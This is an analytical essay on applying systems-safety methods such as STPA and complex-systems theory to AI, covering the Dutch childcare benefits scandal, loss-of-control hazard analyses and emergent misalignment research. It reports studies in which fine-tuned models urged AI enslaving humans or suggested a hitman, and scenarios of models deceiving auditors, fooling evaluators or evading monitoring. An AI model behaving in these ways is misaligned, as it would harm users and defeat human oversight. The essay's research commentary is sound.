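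In the benefits case, the tax authorities used their own system. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a "risk classification model", adopted in 2013, which scored applications for childcare benefits partly on whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. When an application scored high, the authorities suspended payments and assigned the case to a civil servant, who could not see what had produced the score. They could reclaim everything a family had received, often tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature. If a parent they had labeled a fraudster owed more than €3,000, they assumed intent or gross negligence by default and refused repayment in installments.

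In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded that the benefits department had discriminated unlawfully. The authority's chairman said that "the whole system was set up and used in a discriminatory manner", the Associated Press reported in *Dutch watchdog* (2020). The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later analyzed all applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that parents of foreign descent had been up to twice as likely to face checks, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022). A parliamentary committee called its report on the affair *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), and the cabinet fell the following month. By mid-2021, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims.

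Applying the four conditions to each system separately gives a clearer result than Dobbe's sentence.

| Condition | SyRI | Childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Failed in part: detecting fraud was a legitimate aim, but the law did not balance it fairly against privacy | Failed: the office had to seize enough money to pay for its fraud detection, and no constraint protected innocent families |
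| Action | Met: officials could investigate the people named in a report | Met: the office could stop payments and reclaim years of benefits |
| Observability | Failed for citizens and outsiders, who could not see how the system was used | Failed: civil servants could not see the reasons for a score, and parents who asked what was wrong often got no answer |
| Model | Impossible to check: the law did not indicate which facts justified suspicion | Failed: the office treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk and ignored what a false accusation does to a family |

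The action condition was met in both cases. Dobbe's condition requires only that a controller have enough power to act, and the benefits office had too much. Limits on that power belong under the goal condition, which failed for political reasons. Ministers and officials had chosen a harsh policy, so an engineer who noticed the missing constraint would have had to persuade them to want it.

Dobbe writes that AI systems "played a central role" in the harm. Amnesty International, whose report is about the algorithm, calls it a "small but important" aspect of the scandal. Amnesty's description seems closer to the facts. A more accurate model would have selected fewer innocent families, but the office would still have ruined families that had made small mistakes. This supports Dobbe's larger argument, because repairing the algorithm would not have been enough to prevent the harm.

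The Dutch childcare benefits case also suggests a limit to hazard analysis. In 2016 and 2017, four government advisory bodies warned that the design of the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble, but those responsible took years to admit the scale of the problem. They might have ignored a hazard analysis too. A second parliamentary inquiry concluded that the same thing could happen again unless officials changed how they regarded people's rights, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

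### Trials on AI systems

Researchers have since tried such methods on AI, starting with the practitioners who would use them. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 people who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. They introduced each person to STPA and to an older method, failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part could fail, score each failure for severity, likelihood and detection, and multiply the scores to decide which to fix first.

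Most of the practitioners liked the structure. Their own work was improvised, with several competing definitions of risk, and many of them had to persuade product teams whose success depended on launches. The practitioners also liked that STPA starts with the people affected and what they stand to lose. They were less hopeful about getting their companies to use it. One product manager said that the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies would need to hire an entirely new type of person. A research scientist had found it very difficult to get people to write down a model of the entire system, which STPA's second step requires.

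The practitioners gave only first impressions. The interviewer explained each method in about five minutes, using a car tire and a surgical technique as examples, and discussed it with them for another ten. None of them had expertise in safety engineering, and they had too little time to comment properly on STPA's last step. The study is therefore decent evidence about the obstacles inside companies, but it cannot show whether STPA works on AI.

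Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, carried out full analyses of three systems: a Dutch program to warn doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian program that learns by trial and error how much insulin to give a diabetic patient, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The lead author met two researchers monthly for eight months about the insulin program. She interviewed eight people about the image generators and ran a workshop on them for 15. For the sepsis program, she relied mainly on one meeting and a published article.

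The authors kept the steps of STPA but had to adapt some of the ideas behind them. The losses they considered included privacy, creativity and diversity as well as death and injury. Some components also changed roles. The sepsis program advises doctors if they may ignore it, but it in effect controls them if the hospital requires them to follow its warnings. Even if the program alone did well in an accuracy test, a doctor who misunderstood a warning could still make the wrong diagnosis. The authors also added a kind of scenario that they think conventional STPA tends to overlook, in which retraining, an update or a new use gives a system abilities that its safeguards were not designed for. *RL-STPA* (2026) likewise reinterprets the steps for systems that learn by trial and error.

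Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied hazard analysis to the most capable models. He worked alone from a published scenario in which an AI company lets a language model run experiments on its confidential code without knowing whether the model is trustworthy. He found ways this could go wrong that involved people as much as software. For example, staff might delay shutting the model down after a leak because they were under pressure to finish their research, or the model might persuade a human auditor that malicious work was harmless.

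Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) did a similar analysis of the risk of losing control of AI agents inside the company that builds them, in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They defined loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably check, reverse or stop an AI's changes to the company's code and infrastructure in time to prevent serious harm. They combined STPA with two related methods and applied them to an imaginary company based on the public documents of real ones.

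Those documents described monitoring and access controls in some detail but were much vaguer about who was in charge. They mentioned a power to pause or restrict a model without specifying who held it. They also named someone who could widen a model's deployment, but nobody who could narrow it. STPA showed how an order to stop an agent could come too late because the company's procedures were slow or a warning was stuck in a queue. The analysis also suggested that safeguards might weaken gradually as people made reasonable adjustments to cope with more and more AI-written code. Carlucci and colleagues note that they have not confirmed any of these hazards at a real company, and that companies may well have assigned the missing responsibilities internally.

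None of these exercises compared STPA with another method, or with a few experienced engineers discussing the same system for an afternoon. They show that analysts can apply the procedure to AI and get plausible results, but not that it finds hazards a less formal method would miss, which is the advantage Mylius claims for it. His closest evidence of a measured benefit is a pilot study at Google, but that study was about keeping online services running. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and Google judged that finding them earlier would likely have prevented at least four major incidents. If an AI company could get similar results, STPA would cost little relative to its benefits. Mylius recommends that companies run a small trial and record its cost and any new hazards it finds.

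### Requirements for a model without a fixed purpose

Leveson wrote in 2012 that nearly all the serious accidents involving software in the previous twenty years had come from flawed requirements, not coding errors. She thought the worst problems arose when no one knew what a program should do or must not do. General-purpose language models look like an extreme case, because their developers cannot list everything that customers will use them for. Dobbe concludes that the difficulty of setting reasonable safety requirements, together with the models' complexity and flexibility, makes them "unsafe by design".

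The practitioners whom Rismani and colleagues interviewed also doubted that either method would work on a system with no defined application, or with many. The later case studies avoided this problem by choosing one use. The study of image generators drew the system's boundary around making and publishing a particular storyboard, where somebody controls the prompts, the filters and the decision to publish. Mylius picked a single job inside an AI company, as did Carlucci's group. This is a reasonable way to analyze the chosen use, but a developer with millions of customers cannot repeat the analysis for every customer's use.

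Dobbe's verdict still seems too sweeping, because some constraints do not depend on the task. A company can forbid an agent from sending confidential code to outsiders whether the agent is fixing a bug or writing a report. Other constraints are harder to make precise. A rule against "harmful content" does not specify the threshold for an image filter, and a stricter threshold blocks more harmless pictures along with the harmful ones.

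*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), named after a common measure of a model's accuracy, leaves open whether Leveson's approach will prove useful for AI. It also warns that the more detailed an analysis is, the more likely people are to assume a system is safe because it passed. This warning applies to Mylius's proposal to use STPA to support safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. He argues that a company without a systematic method cannot be confident that it has missed nothing important. That may be true, but a company with such a method could still miss something, and might be less inclined to look. Mylius recognizes that analysis can turn into paperwork, citing the official review of the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan, and advises companies to keep the work focused on action.

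### Present harm and extinction

Dobbe agrees with the 2022 posts that technical work on models will not be enough to make AI safe. He differs from them mainly in whom he most wants to protect. He begins with people whom governments and companies have already harmed, and he is concerned with power. He writes that any method that maps who controls whom will "redraw, solidify and impose power relationships", and he wants vulnerable people to have a say in the mapping. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) explores one way to involve more people, by combining STPA with participatory mapping and algorithm registers, the public lists in which governments describe the algorithms they use.

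All six losses on Mylius's list are losses to the AI company, including its intellectual property, reputation and money. Carlucci and colleagues also take the company's point of view, and treat society as a separate stakeholder at a higher level, because mixing the two levels would make the analysis too diffuse to be useful. But if the Dutch tax office had listed only its own losses, it could have followed every step of STPA correctly and still left out the harm to the families.

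Hendrycks and Woodside start from extinction, a loss that needs little negotiation because it would affect everyone. But their evidence has to come from accidents of other kinds, whereas Dobbe can study what went wrong and point to victims, court rulings and parliamentary inquiries.

The 2022 posts described critics focused on fairness as a threat to safety culture in machine learning. This fits poorly with the posts' argument that regulation, incentives and attitudes affect safety indirectly, because people who press companies to answer for today's harms presumably influence all three. The complaint could still be justified if such critics mostly discouraged researchers from working on safety, but that would need evidence.

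Dobbe and Inioluwa Deborah Raji had already made the opposing case in a 2020 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, whose title refers to a well-known 2016 research agenda that concentrated on technical faults. As Dobbe summarizes it, they argued that technical components alone cannot explain the accidents AI systems have in practice, and that researchers should expect models to fail and examine the safeguards around them. In his 2025 response to the International AI Safety Report, he similarly complained that AI safety was stuck in technical terms. The objection has some force against the 2021 paper on unsolved problems by Hendrycks and his coauthors, since all four of its areas consist of technical research. It has much less force against the 2022 posts, in which Hendrycks and Woodside also complained that safety researchers neglected sociotechnical factors.

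The trials suggest that people with either set of worries can use many of the same tools. Carlucci and colleagues studied loss of control, which mainly concerns people worried about catastrophe. They found unassigned responsibilities and slow feedback, the kinds of problems Dobbe looks for. But one of their methods assumes that people and machines work as well as they can under imperfect conditions, so it would not cover an AI that deliberately adapted its behavior to evade monitoring, which is what some people worried about extinction are afraid of.

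## Neural networks as complex systems

Developers choose a neural network's architecture, its training data and a score to improve, but training determines its internal workings. Engineers therefore cannot ask a designer what each part is meant to do, as they usually can with a machine's components. Hendrycks and Woodside concluded that the network is itself a complex system, like the company that runs it, and that lessons from other complex systems apply to it. Two predictions from these lessons can be checked against later evidence: networks will behave in ways their developers did not foresee, and examining a network's parts separately will explain relatively little of what it does.

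### The four hallmarks

A network consists of layers of simple units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. Training adjusts the weights, of which a large model has billions, to reduce a measure of error called the loss. In their 2022 post on complex systems, Hendrycks and Woodside listed four hallmarks of complexity in such networks:

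- distributed functions: the network spreads a concept over many units and stores parts of it more than once;
- many weak nonlinear connections: most weights are not zero, so each unit slightly affects many others;
- self-organization: developers choose the loss, and training determines what the network contains;
- adaptivity: some models adjust to a few examples in a prompt, and others go on learning while in use.

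The nonlinear function allows the effect of one input to depend on another. Suppose a unit adds two inputs, subtracts 1, and outputs 0 if the result is negative. If one input is 1 and the other is 0, the unit outputs 0. If both are 1, it outputs 1. Someone who switched on the inputs one at a time would conclude that neither does anything. Without such functions, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer, because multiplying by one set of weights and then by another is the same as multiplying once by their product.

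There is good evidence that functions are distributed across a neural network. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that models often keep most of their behavior after researchers remove entire layers. Single neurons also often respond to several unrelated things.

Adaptivity is the weakest of the four. A released model usually has fixed weights, and whatever it picks up from a prompt is gone when the conversation ends, whereas bacteria that have become resistant to a drug stay resistant.

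A system can also have the hallmarks without being hard to manage. The small networks that banks began using in the 1990s to read handwritten checks had at least the first three, and nobody worried about losing control of them. Size, generality and the freedom to act probably matter more to safety than complexity alone.

### Gall's maxims

Most of the lessons in the 2022 post came from *The Systems Bible* by John Gall, a Michigan pediatrician. Gall first self-published it in 1975, as *General Systemantics*, after 30 publishers had rejected it. The book is a partly humorous collection of maxims about how governments, railways, post offices and other large organizations go wrong. Hendrycks put it on the reading list for his textbook's chapter on complex systems.

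| Lesson | The 2022 reading for AI | Can anyone test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Systems develop goals of their own as soon as they exist | Expect goals such as self-preservation and gaining power | Not as worded. A test needs someone to name the goal and the conditions beforehand |
| Goals within the system come first | A model may pursue a different objective from the one its developers specified | Yes, by putting the model in new situations and seeing which objective it pursues |
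| Structure does not ordinarily reveal how a complex system will fail | Studying the weights, or thinking hard at a whiteboard, will miss some failures | Yes, if inspectors write down their predictions before anyone runs the model |
| People discover the crucial variables by accident | Tinkering produces many of the breakthroughs in AI | Only loosely. It is a generalization about history |
| A large system does not behave like a small one enlarged | New abilities and failures will appear as models grow | Yes, by comparing models of different sizes |
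| A system that depends on human reliability is unreliable | Human feedback will not be enough, and other AI systems may have to help with oversight | Hardly. It is close to true by definition |
| A complex system that works grew out of a simple one that worked | Make today's simpler models safe, then scale up carefully | Not until someone defines "grew out of" |

Hendrycks and Woodside wrote that complex-systems theory can be used to predict as well as to explain. One of their examples is mesa-optimization, in which training produces a model that itself searches for ways to reach an objective, which may differ from its developers'. They thought systems theory had predicted this for decades in more general terms, as when a department gathers power and bends a whole company to its own purposes.

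This gives the theory too much credit. Gall did not specify which systems would acquire which goals, or when, so almost any disappointing organization would confirm his maxim. He also wrote that all systems are infinitely complex. If that were literally true, it would be pointless to argue that neural networks belong to a special class.

Two of the lessons are in tension. If large systems behave differently from small ones, a small model's safety is weak evidence that its larger successor will be safe, yet Gall's last maxim is to start small. *Complex Systems for AI Safety*, a chapter of Hendrycks's textbook, concedes that scaling up a safe system is not guaranteed to work, but argues that it is more likely to work than building a large system from scratch. That is reasonable for a city or a software company, but developers usually train a large model from random starting weights rather than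 enlarging a smaller trained one. They reuse their training methods and experience, but the small model's good behavior does not transfer directly to the next model.

### Steinhardt's extension

In 2023 Jacob Steinhardt, who ran the Berkeley lab where Hendrycks did his doctorate, argued in a blog post that standard engineering is not enough for neural networks. He called them complex adaptive systems, whose parts adapt to their surroundings and to one another. Attempts to control such systems often don't work as intended. For example, when a city builds a highway to relieve congestion, more people decide to drive and the congestion returns. Hendrycks's textbook describes a similar case from Argentina, which taxed bachelors around 1900 but exempted any man who could prove that a woman had turned him down, so bachelors paid women to say they had rejected them.

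Steinhardt took three standard principles of engineering and argued that each falls short:

- Reliability. A government can test a message on many audiences and send it through many channels, but people may still react against it.
- Modularity, or building a system from separate parts. The US Constitution separates the branches of government, but over time each branch has found ways to extend its powers.
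- Redundancy. If the city closes one street, drivers use the next one. Having several parts that do the same job makes a system harder to analyze and to change.

All three illustrations come from society, not neural networks. In the last one, Steinhardt meant duplication inside the system that needs controlling. Hendrycks and Mazeika, who put redundancy first among their principles of safe design, meant backup safeguards, so the two positions only seem to conflict. A company might well want a second monitor watching a model and also want the model not to store the same unwanted behavior in several places.

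One of several measures Steinhardt suggested adding to ordinary engineering was to avoid rewarding bad behavior in small steps. Doctors give enough of an antibiotic to kill all the bacteria, because a low dose leaves survivors that can evolve resistance. Similarly, developers who start with error-prone human evaluators and gradually improve them may teach a model to fool the weak ones, then the slightly better ones. Steinhardt preferred to start with good oversight, so that successful deception would require a large jump from what the model already does. A reader objected that good oversight will not exist once a model is much more capable than its overseers. This is a serious difficulty for future models, but the advice still applies to models that people can check.

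He also recommended:

- considering whether to build certain systems at all;
- using a variety of models, so that one can stop another that has picked up bad goals;
- avoiding feedback loops in which a model rapidly improves its own abilities or shifts its goals;
- making a model safe from the start of training, and leaving tool use until later;
- training models to stop pursuing a goal after a certain point.

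The first of these restores part of Perrow's advice that Hendrycks and Mazeika had left out. Steinhardt compared machine learning with synthetic biology, where people recognize that some organisms, such as engineered viruses, should not exist or need a strong justification. He thought people in machine learning lacked this habit and should develop it. He was less sure about variety, because models with different goals may compete and together produce something worse.

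Steinhardt expected readers to object that the analogy was weak because people, animals and companies are agents and neurons are not. He replied that agency could arise at a level between the neuron and the whole network. He suggested that in obsessive-compulsive disorder, part of a brain acquires a compulsion and defends it with rationalizations, although no single neuron wants anything. He also pointed out that models interact with users, other software and the internet. For instance, users look for prompts that get around a safeguard, and the developers then have to respond.

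The comparison with the disorder only suggests what might happen. The point about users is much stronger because it requires no theory of what goes on inside the network. But it treats the model and its users together as the complex adaptive system, and leaves open whether the network is one by itself. Steinhardt wrote that resistance to change and emergent goals were "not yet commonplace" in deep networks, though he expected them.

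### Circularity, repetition and reduction

One of Steinhardt's readers called the thesis partly circular, because if "complex" means hard to understand, it is unsurprising that complex systems are hard to control. Steinhardt can answer this, since he defines complex systems by their interacting, adaptive parts, not by difficulty. The 2022 post is more open to the objection because it introduces complex systems as ones that people cannot explain well by analyzing the parts, then presents the failure of such analysis as the central lesson. The four hallmarks would avoid the circularity, since anyone can check for them without first deciding whether a network is hard to understand. The difficulty would then have to be shown by evidence, and the banks' check readers show that it does not always follow from the hallmarks.

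The same reader noticed that most of Steinhardt's examples stop after one attempt. A city that has watched a new highway fill up can try charging drivers next. Since these systems give feedback, people should learn something from each failure. The reader also thought Steinhardt should have asked how many more abuses there would have been without the separation of powers. Both criticisms seem right, and they weaken his case against ordinary engineering, which has always relied on repeated attempts. Repeated attempts help less if the system also adapts to each one, as bacteria do, or if nobody survives the first failure.

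The reader also remarked that GPT-4 had written several of the arguments and so was evidently easy to control. Steinhardt had used the model for examples and help with the lessons. This point is weaker, because writing a list on request shows only that a model will follow an easy instruction.

A reader of the 2022 post disputed its claim that "reductionism is not enough". He argued that reductive methods fail on nonlinear systems only if people insist on combining the parts with linear equations, a mistake epidemiologists avoid.

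Their simplest model shows what he meant. Let *s* be the share of people who can still catch a disease and *i* the share who are infected. If infected people pass it on at rate β and recover at rate γ, then the infected share changes at the rate

β*si* − γ*i* = (β*s* − γ)*i*.

The product *si* makes the model nonlinear, but it is still easy to predict from the model that the epidemic will shrink once *s* falls below γ/β. If each case would infect three others in a population with no immunity, β/γ is 3, and the epidemic starts to shrink once two-thirds of people are immune.

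The model can also account for one of Steinhardt's examples. He wrote that during parts of the COVID-19 pandemic, society seemed to have a goal of keeping each case infecting about one other person, because people relaxed when case numbers fell and took care when they rose. A modeler can reproduce this apparent goal by adding one assumption about behavior, that β falls as *i* rises. Infections then tend to settle near the level where β*s* equals γ, at which each case infects one other.

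The objection is right that nonlinearity and feedback alone do not make a system impossible to analyze, so the claim is wrong as Hendrycks and Woodside worded it. The epidemic example still supports a narrower claim, that studying parts in isolation is not enough, because an epidemic depends on contact between people. The epidemic model also works only because someone found the right few quantities to track, and it ignores nearly everything else about the people involved. In 2022 nobody knew which quantities to track in a large language model.

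### Sudden abilities

In the same year, Jason Wei and colleagues reported that language models gained some abilities abruptly as they grew, and called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. According to *Emergence* (2025), a review of the concept across the sciences, they took the underlying idea from the physicist Philip Anderson, who had argued in "More Is Different" that large collections of things follow rules of their own. Their finding looked like good support for Gall's maxim about large systems.

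*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) describes a typical example. On three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion weights was right 1% of the time, one with 13 billion 8%, and one with 175 billion 80%. But Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that some such jumps come from how researchers score answers. An addition counts as correct only if every digit is correct. If an answer has three digits and a model's chance of getting each one right is independent of the others, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% of digits correct. That progress is steady, especially since the last model is more than 13 times the size of the second. Other researchers doubt that this explanation covers every case.

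The reply is only partly reassuring for safety. Someone who scored individual digits could have predicted the improvement, but a user who needs the whole sum to be correct would still have found the small models useless and the large one fairly good. A developer worried about a dangerous ability would need to know beforehand which partial skill to measure.

Krakauer and colleagues make a more basic objection, that complexity scientists do not use "emergence" to mean abrupt improvement. In their sense, a property emerges, suddenly or not, when a few large-scale quantities are enough to predict a system without its small-scale details. Engineers, for example, describe flowing water by its pressure and mass and ignore the molecules. Krakauer and colleagues found the evidence for this kind of emergence in language models suggestive but incomplete. One of the better cases was a small model trained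 only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. It had formed an internal representation of the board, though later researchers suspected that this representation was closer to a collection of rules of thumb.

In 2022, Hendrycks, Woodside and Steinhardt treated emergence as a reason why neural networks are hard to predict and control, but Krakauer and colleagues think it makes a complicated system manageable because it allows people to ignore most of the parts. If networks are emergent in Krakauer and colleagues' sense, safety researchers should expect to find a few quantities that matter, as epidemiologists did.

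### Emergent misalignment

A clearer surprise came in 2025. The fullest account is *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model a little further on 6,000 coding tasks. Each answer contained a security flaw that it did not mention. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave vicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. It claimed that AI should enslave humans, and advised a user who was tired of her husband to consider a hitman. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model.

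The same training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had asked for, for example for a security class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model responds to the apparent intent behind the code as well as to the code itself. They got a similar result by training on number sequences, such as ones containing 666, that a model had written under instructions to be evil, although the effect was strongest when the test questions resembled the training data.

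Model size made a difference, in line with Gall's maxim. The effect was almost absent in GPT-4o-mini and rose to about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1. But other researchers have produced it in models with as few as half a billion weights, so it seems to grow with scale and may not appear suddenly at any particular size.

In the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the researchers write that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had predicted such behavior. This gives modest support to the lesson that people find failures by running a system and not by studying its design. The support is only modest because Hendrycks and Woodside expected surprises of some kind, and a forecast that vague would have been hard to prove wrong. A developer also could not have known from it to check whether training a model on bad code leads to bad advice about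 marriage.

The effect may also have been more predictable than it seemed. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on the test questions, recorded before the narrow training, could predict how aligned its answers would be afterward. The model's structure therefore held some information about the failure beforehand, but the researchers knew what to look for only because Betley's group had already discovered the effect.

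### Taking networks apart

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network from its smallest working parts, the neurons and the circuits they form. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for more of it in an April 2025 essay and hoped for something like an MRI scanner for AI within five to ten years. Hendrycks and Hiscott replied the following month with the complex-systems view. They wrote that meteorologists do not follow every molecule in the air and that few psychologists explain a person neuron by neuron.

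They also argued that leading models are too large for a short explanation to be adequate. The weights of such a model fill terabytes, while a person can use an explanation of perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph were enough, the model could presumably be far smaller. A summary would also leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

Their strongest evidence is the record of interpretability research. Researchers' maps seemed to show which parts of a picture an image classifier relied on, but one method's maps barely changed when layers of the network were randomized. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern until researchers tried another set of sentences. A DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, but those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly. In March 2025, DeepMind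 researchers gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, then their main method, after these did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes a model's activity as a small number of active features, each of which may correspond to a recognizable idea. A month after Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote that the returns from interpretability had been "roughly nonexistent", Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used this method to explain a good deal of emergent misalignment. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they recorded the features in GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning it on bad advice. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. They then artificially strengthened each one to see whether it made the original model misbehave, and narrowed the set to ten.

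The most powerful of the ten seemed to represent a toxic character. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. It was active in every misaligned model the researchers examined, sometimes before the ordinary tests detected a problem. About 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. This is the kind of learning from repeated attempts that Steinhardt's reader had in mind.

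Both sides can cite this result as support. Wang and colleagues used the method that Hendrycks and Hiscott had singled out as a disappointment, but they found a persona, which is closer to a psychological explanation than to a wiring diagram. A persona is a pattern of activity across many neurons, which is what Hendrycks and Hiscott had recommended studying, in an approach called representation engineering. Their argument from size also proves less than it seems to, because a paragraph that cannot explain everything a model does may still explain one dangerous behavior, which would be useful.

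Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the persona in a model with 14 billion weights before any harmful training. Nadaf ran the model on the same answers twice, once with an instruction that the speaker was reckless and once with an instruction that the speaker was careful. Any difference in the model's internal activity therefore had to come from how the speaker was described. For each of four subjects, including code and medicine, Nadaf summarized this difference in four directions, out of 5,120 in which the activity could vary. The directions for the different subjects overlapped far more than expected by chance.

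After ordinary fine-tuning on bad data, 27.7% of the model's answers were misaligned. When Nadaf blocked the shared directions throughout fine-tuning, none were, while blocking random directions made no difference. Adding the persona to the original model, without fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of answers misaligned. These directions look like the few quantities Krakauer and colleagues would want. But the blocked model also failed to learn the narrow behavior it was being trained on, so the block may have worked largely by preventing the model from learning from the data at all. Nadaf tested only one model, and its judged answers did not show the contrast between training on insecure code and training on the same code presented as teaching material.

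Researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread so widely. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the competing explanations rest on different models and data, so they cannot be compared. It also points out that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice recommend harmful things directly. This variation makes it unlikely that a single toxic character is the whole explanation.

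The persona has also been hard to remove, even after it was found. Nadaf tried three ways of editing the weights after the harmful training, and the tendency survived all of them. In one case, about 97% of the structure that carried the tendency re-formed in the part of the model the edit had cleared. Steinhardt had warned of something like this when he compared redundancy in a network to traffic that moves to the next street.

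## Indirect causes of AI risk

Hendrycks and Woodside thought it was misleading for safety researchers to ask each other how a project directly reduces AI risk. The question favors projects with a short explanation. For example, a company can install a lie detector for language models and catch a deceptive model. A course for new safety researchers has no such explanation, although one of its students may later build the lie detector.

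Researchers call this kind of explanation a theory of impact. Hendrycks and Mazeika objected that people who demand a direct one are assuming linear causation, in which one event leads to the next in a single line. ("Linear" has nothing to do here with the functions inside a neural network.) They listed several patterns that a single line leaves out, including:

- multiple causes, as when a tired tester and a confusing warning together let a dangerous model through;
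- feedback, as when one company cuts a month of testing, its rival cuts two, and the first company then cuts more;
- circular causation, as when few good researchers work on safety because it lacks prestige, and it lacks prestige because few good researchers work on it.

A funder could still ask for a longer explanation that includes the loops. Hendrycks and Woodside accepted this, writing that researchers still need to understand how their work connects to the risk, and that a variable does not deserve funding just because everything interacts. They added that newcomers may lack the expertise to follow some good explanations. That is probably true, but it makes bad explanations harder for a funder to recognize.

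Several examples in the 2022 argument came from public health. Smoking does not guarantee cancer, and a smoker who gets cancer might have got it anyway, but not smoking is clearly a good way to avoid cancer. Nobody can credit a particular child's survival to economic growth, but fewer children die in richer countries.

A factor can contribute to accidents even when no particular accident can be traced to it. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 10% of AI companies with well-staffed safety teams have a serious accident, compared with 12% of companies with understaffed ones. If staffing explains the difference, better staffing would have prevented 2 of every 12 accidents at the understaffed companies. But an investigator who examined any one of the 12 would conclude that it would probably have happened anyway.

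### The contributing factors

Hendrycks and Woodside compiled their list of contributing factors from Perrow, La Porte, Leveson and others. Most of the factors fall into four groups. The examples below are hypothetical.

| Group | Factor | How it could raise the risk from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure and competition | Pressure to deliver quickly | Managers release a model before the testers have finished |
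| | Competitors | A company drops a safeguard because a rival's model is faster without it |
| | Social pressure | Politicians who want to win a race treat every delay as a defeat |
| Incentives and rules | Incentives inside the company | Staff earn bonuses for launches, and whistleblowers lose their jobs |
| | Laws and internal policies | No rule makes companies report incidents, so each learns only from its own |
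| Safety budgets and staff | Money and computing power | The safety team cannot afford to run its tests on the largest model |
| | Size of the team | Nobody has time to look into an odd result |
| | Cost of safeguards | A monitor would double the running costs, so the company leaves it out |
| Weakened inspection or warnings | Alarm fatigue | Reviewers have seen so many false alarms that they dismiss a real one |
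| | Less inspection | A model acquires a dangerous ability during training and nobody notices |

The list also includes safety culture and a lack of backup safeguards. Hendrycks and Woodside followed Leveson in ranking safety culture highest. Hendrycks and Mazeika added the prudence and judgment of leaders.

Some of these factors can work in either direction. Public pressure can force a company to delay a launch or rush one. Alarm fatigue can also affect the public debate, because people may stop listening to safety advocates who keep warning of disasters that do not happen.

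Hendrycks and Woodside also listed how well people reason, whether they prepare for rare disasters, how widely they extend moral concern, and whether malevolent people hold power. These much broader conditions probably matter, but they affect nearly every large problem, so they give a funder little help in choosing between projects.

Hendrycks and Mazeika offered a formula that covers both direct and indirect work:

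Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication signs mean only that the three factors interact. A chemical company, for example, can use less dangerous chemicals, build its plant far from homes, and give its workers protective clothing. Hendrycks and Mazeika then divided the result by people's ability to cope with an accident. They noted that this ability may be zero if people lose control of a powerful AI, and concluded that existential risks are infinite. But if every existential risk is infinite, people can't use the formula to decide which to work on first.

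### The research field as a complex system

Hendrycks and Woodside also regarded the AI research community as a complex system, and listed reasons why it neglected safety. Companies wanted quick returns for shareholders, while safety features might take years to pay off. Many researchers were optimistic about technology and disliked discussing its risks. Safety problems often fell outside their training. AGI was not a respectable topic, partly because people with other strange-sounding ideas also talked about it. Safety seemed to compete with more popular political causes, such as climate change and inequality. People also generally neglect rare disasters and future generations.

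Each of these reasons is plausible, but Hendrycks and Woodside did not try to find out which mattered most. That matters because the remedies differ. For example, a prize for solving a well-defined problem might attract researchers who think safety is vague, but it would do little about pressure from shareholders.

Hendrycks and Woodside were especially concerned about leading researchers. Experiments on the most advanced models were becoming so expensive that very few people would decide which ones to run, and most top researchers had little sympathy for safety. Hendrycks and Woodside did not think money alone would win them over. They pointed out that Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of deep learning, still held university posts alongside their jobs at Meta and Google, while Yoshua Bengio worked entirely in academia. They thought such researchers cared most about interesting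 problems, so safety researchers should supply some. They also advised critics to contribute to the field before complaining about it.

If experiments are expensive, the executives and investors who pay for them may matter more than the scientists. Hinton came to worry about existential risk, and Kasirzadeh (2024) mentions in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that he left Google to discuss it openly. Safety advocates gained a famous ally, but he gave up whatever say he had over the company's research.

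### Evidence for causes nobody can trace

Statistics can establish the link in the public-health examples. Researchers did not need a trial that made people smoke, because they could compare large numbers of smokers and nonsmokers. The effect of national wealth is harder to isolate, since richer countries also tend to have better schools and cleaner water, but researchers can still compare many countries and years. For existential risk, the lack of outcomes to compare is therefore a bigger problem than the lack of a trial, which Hendrycks and Woodside conceded.

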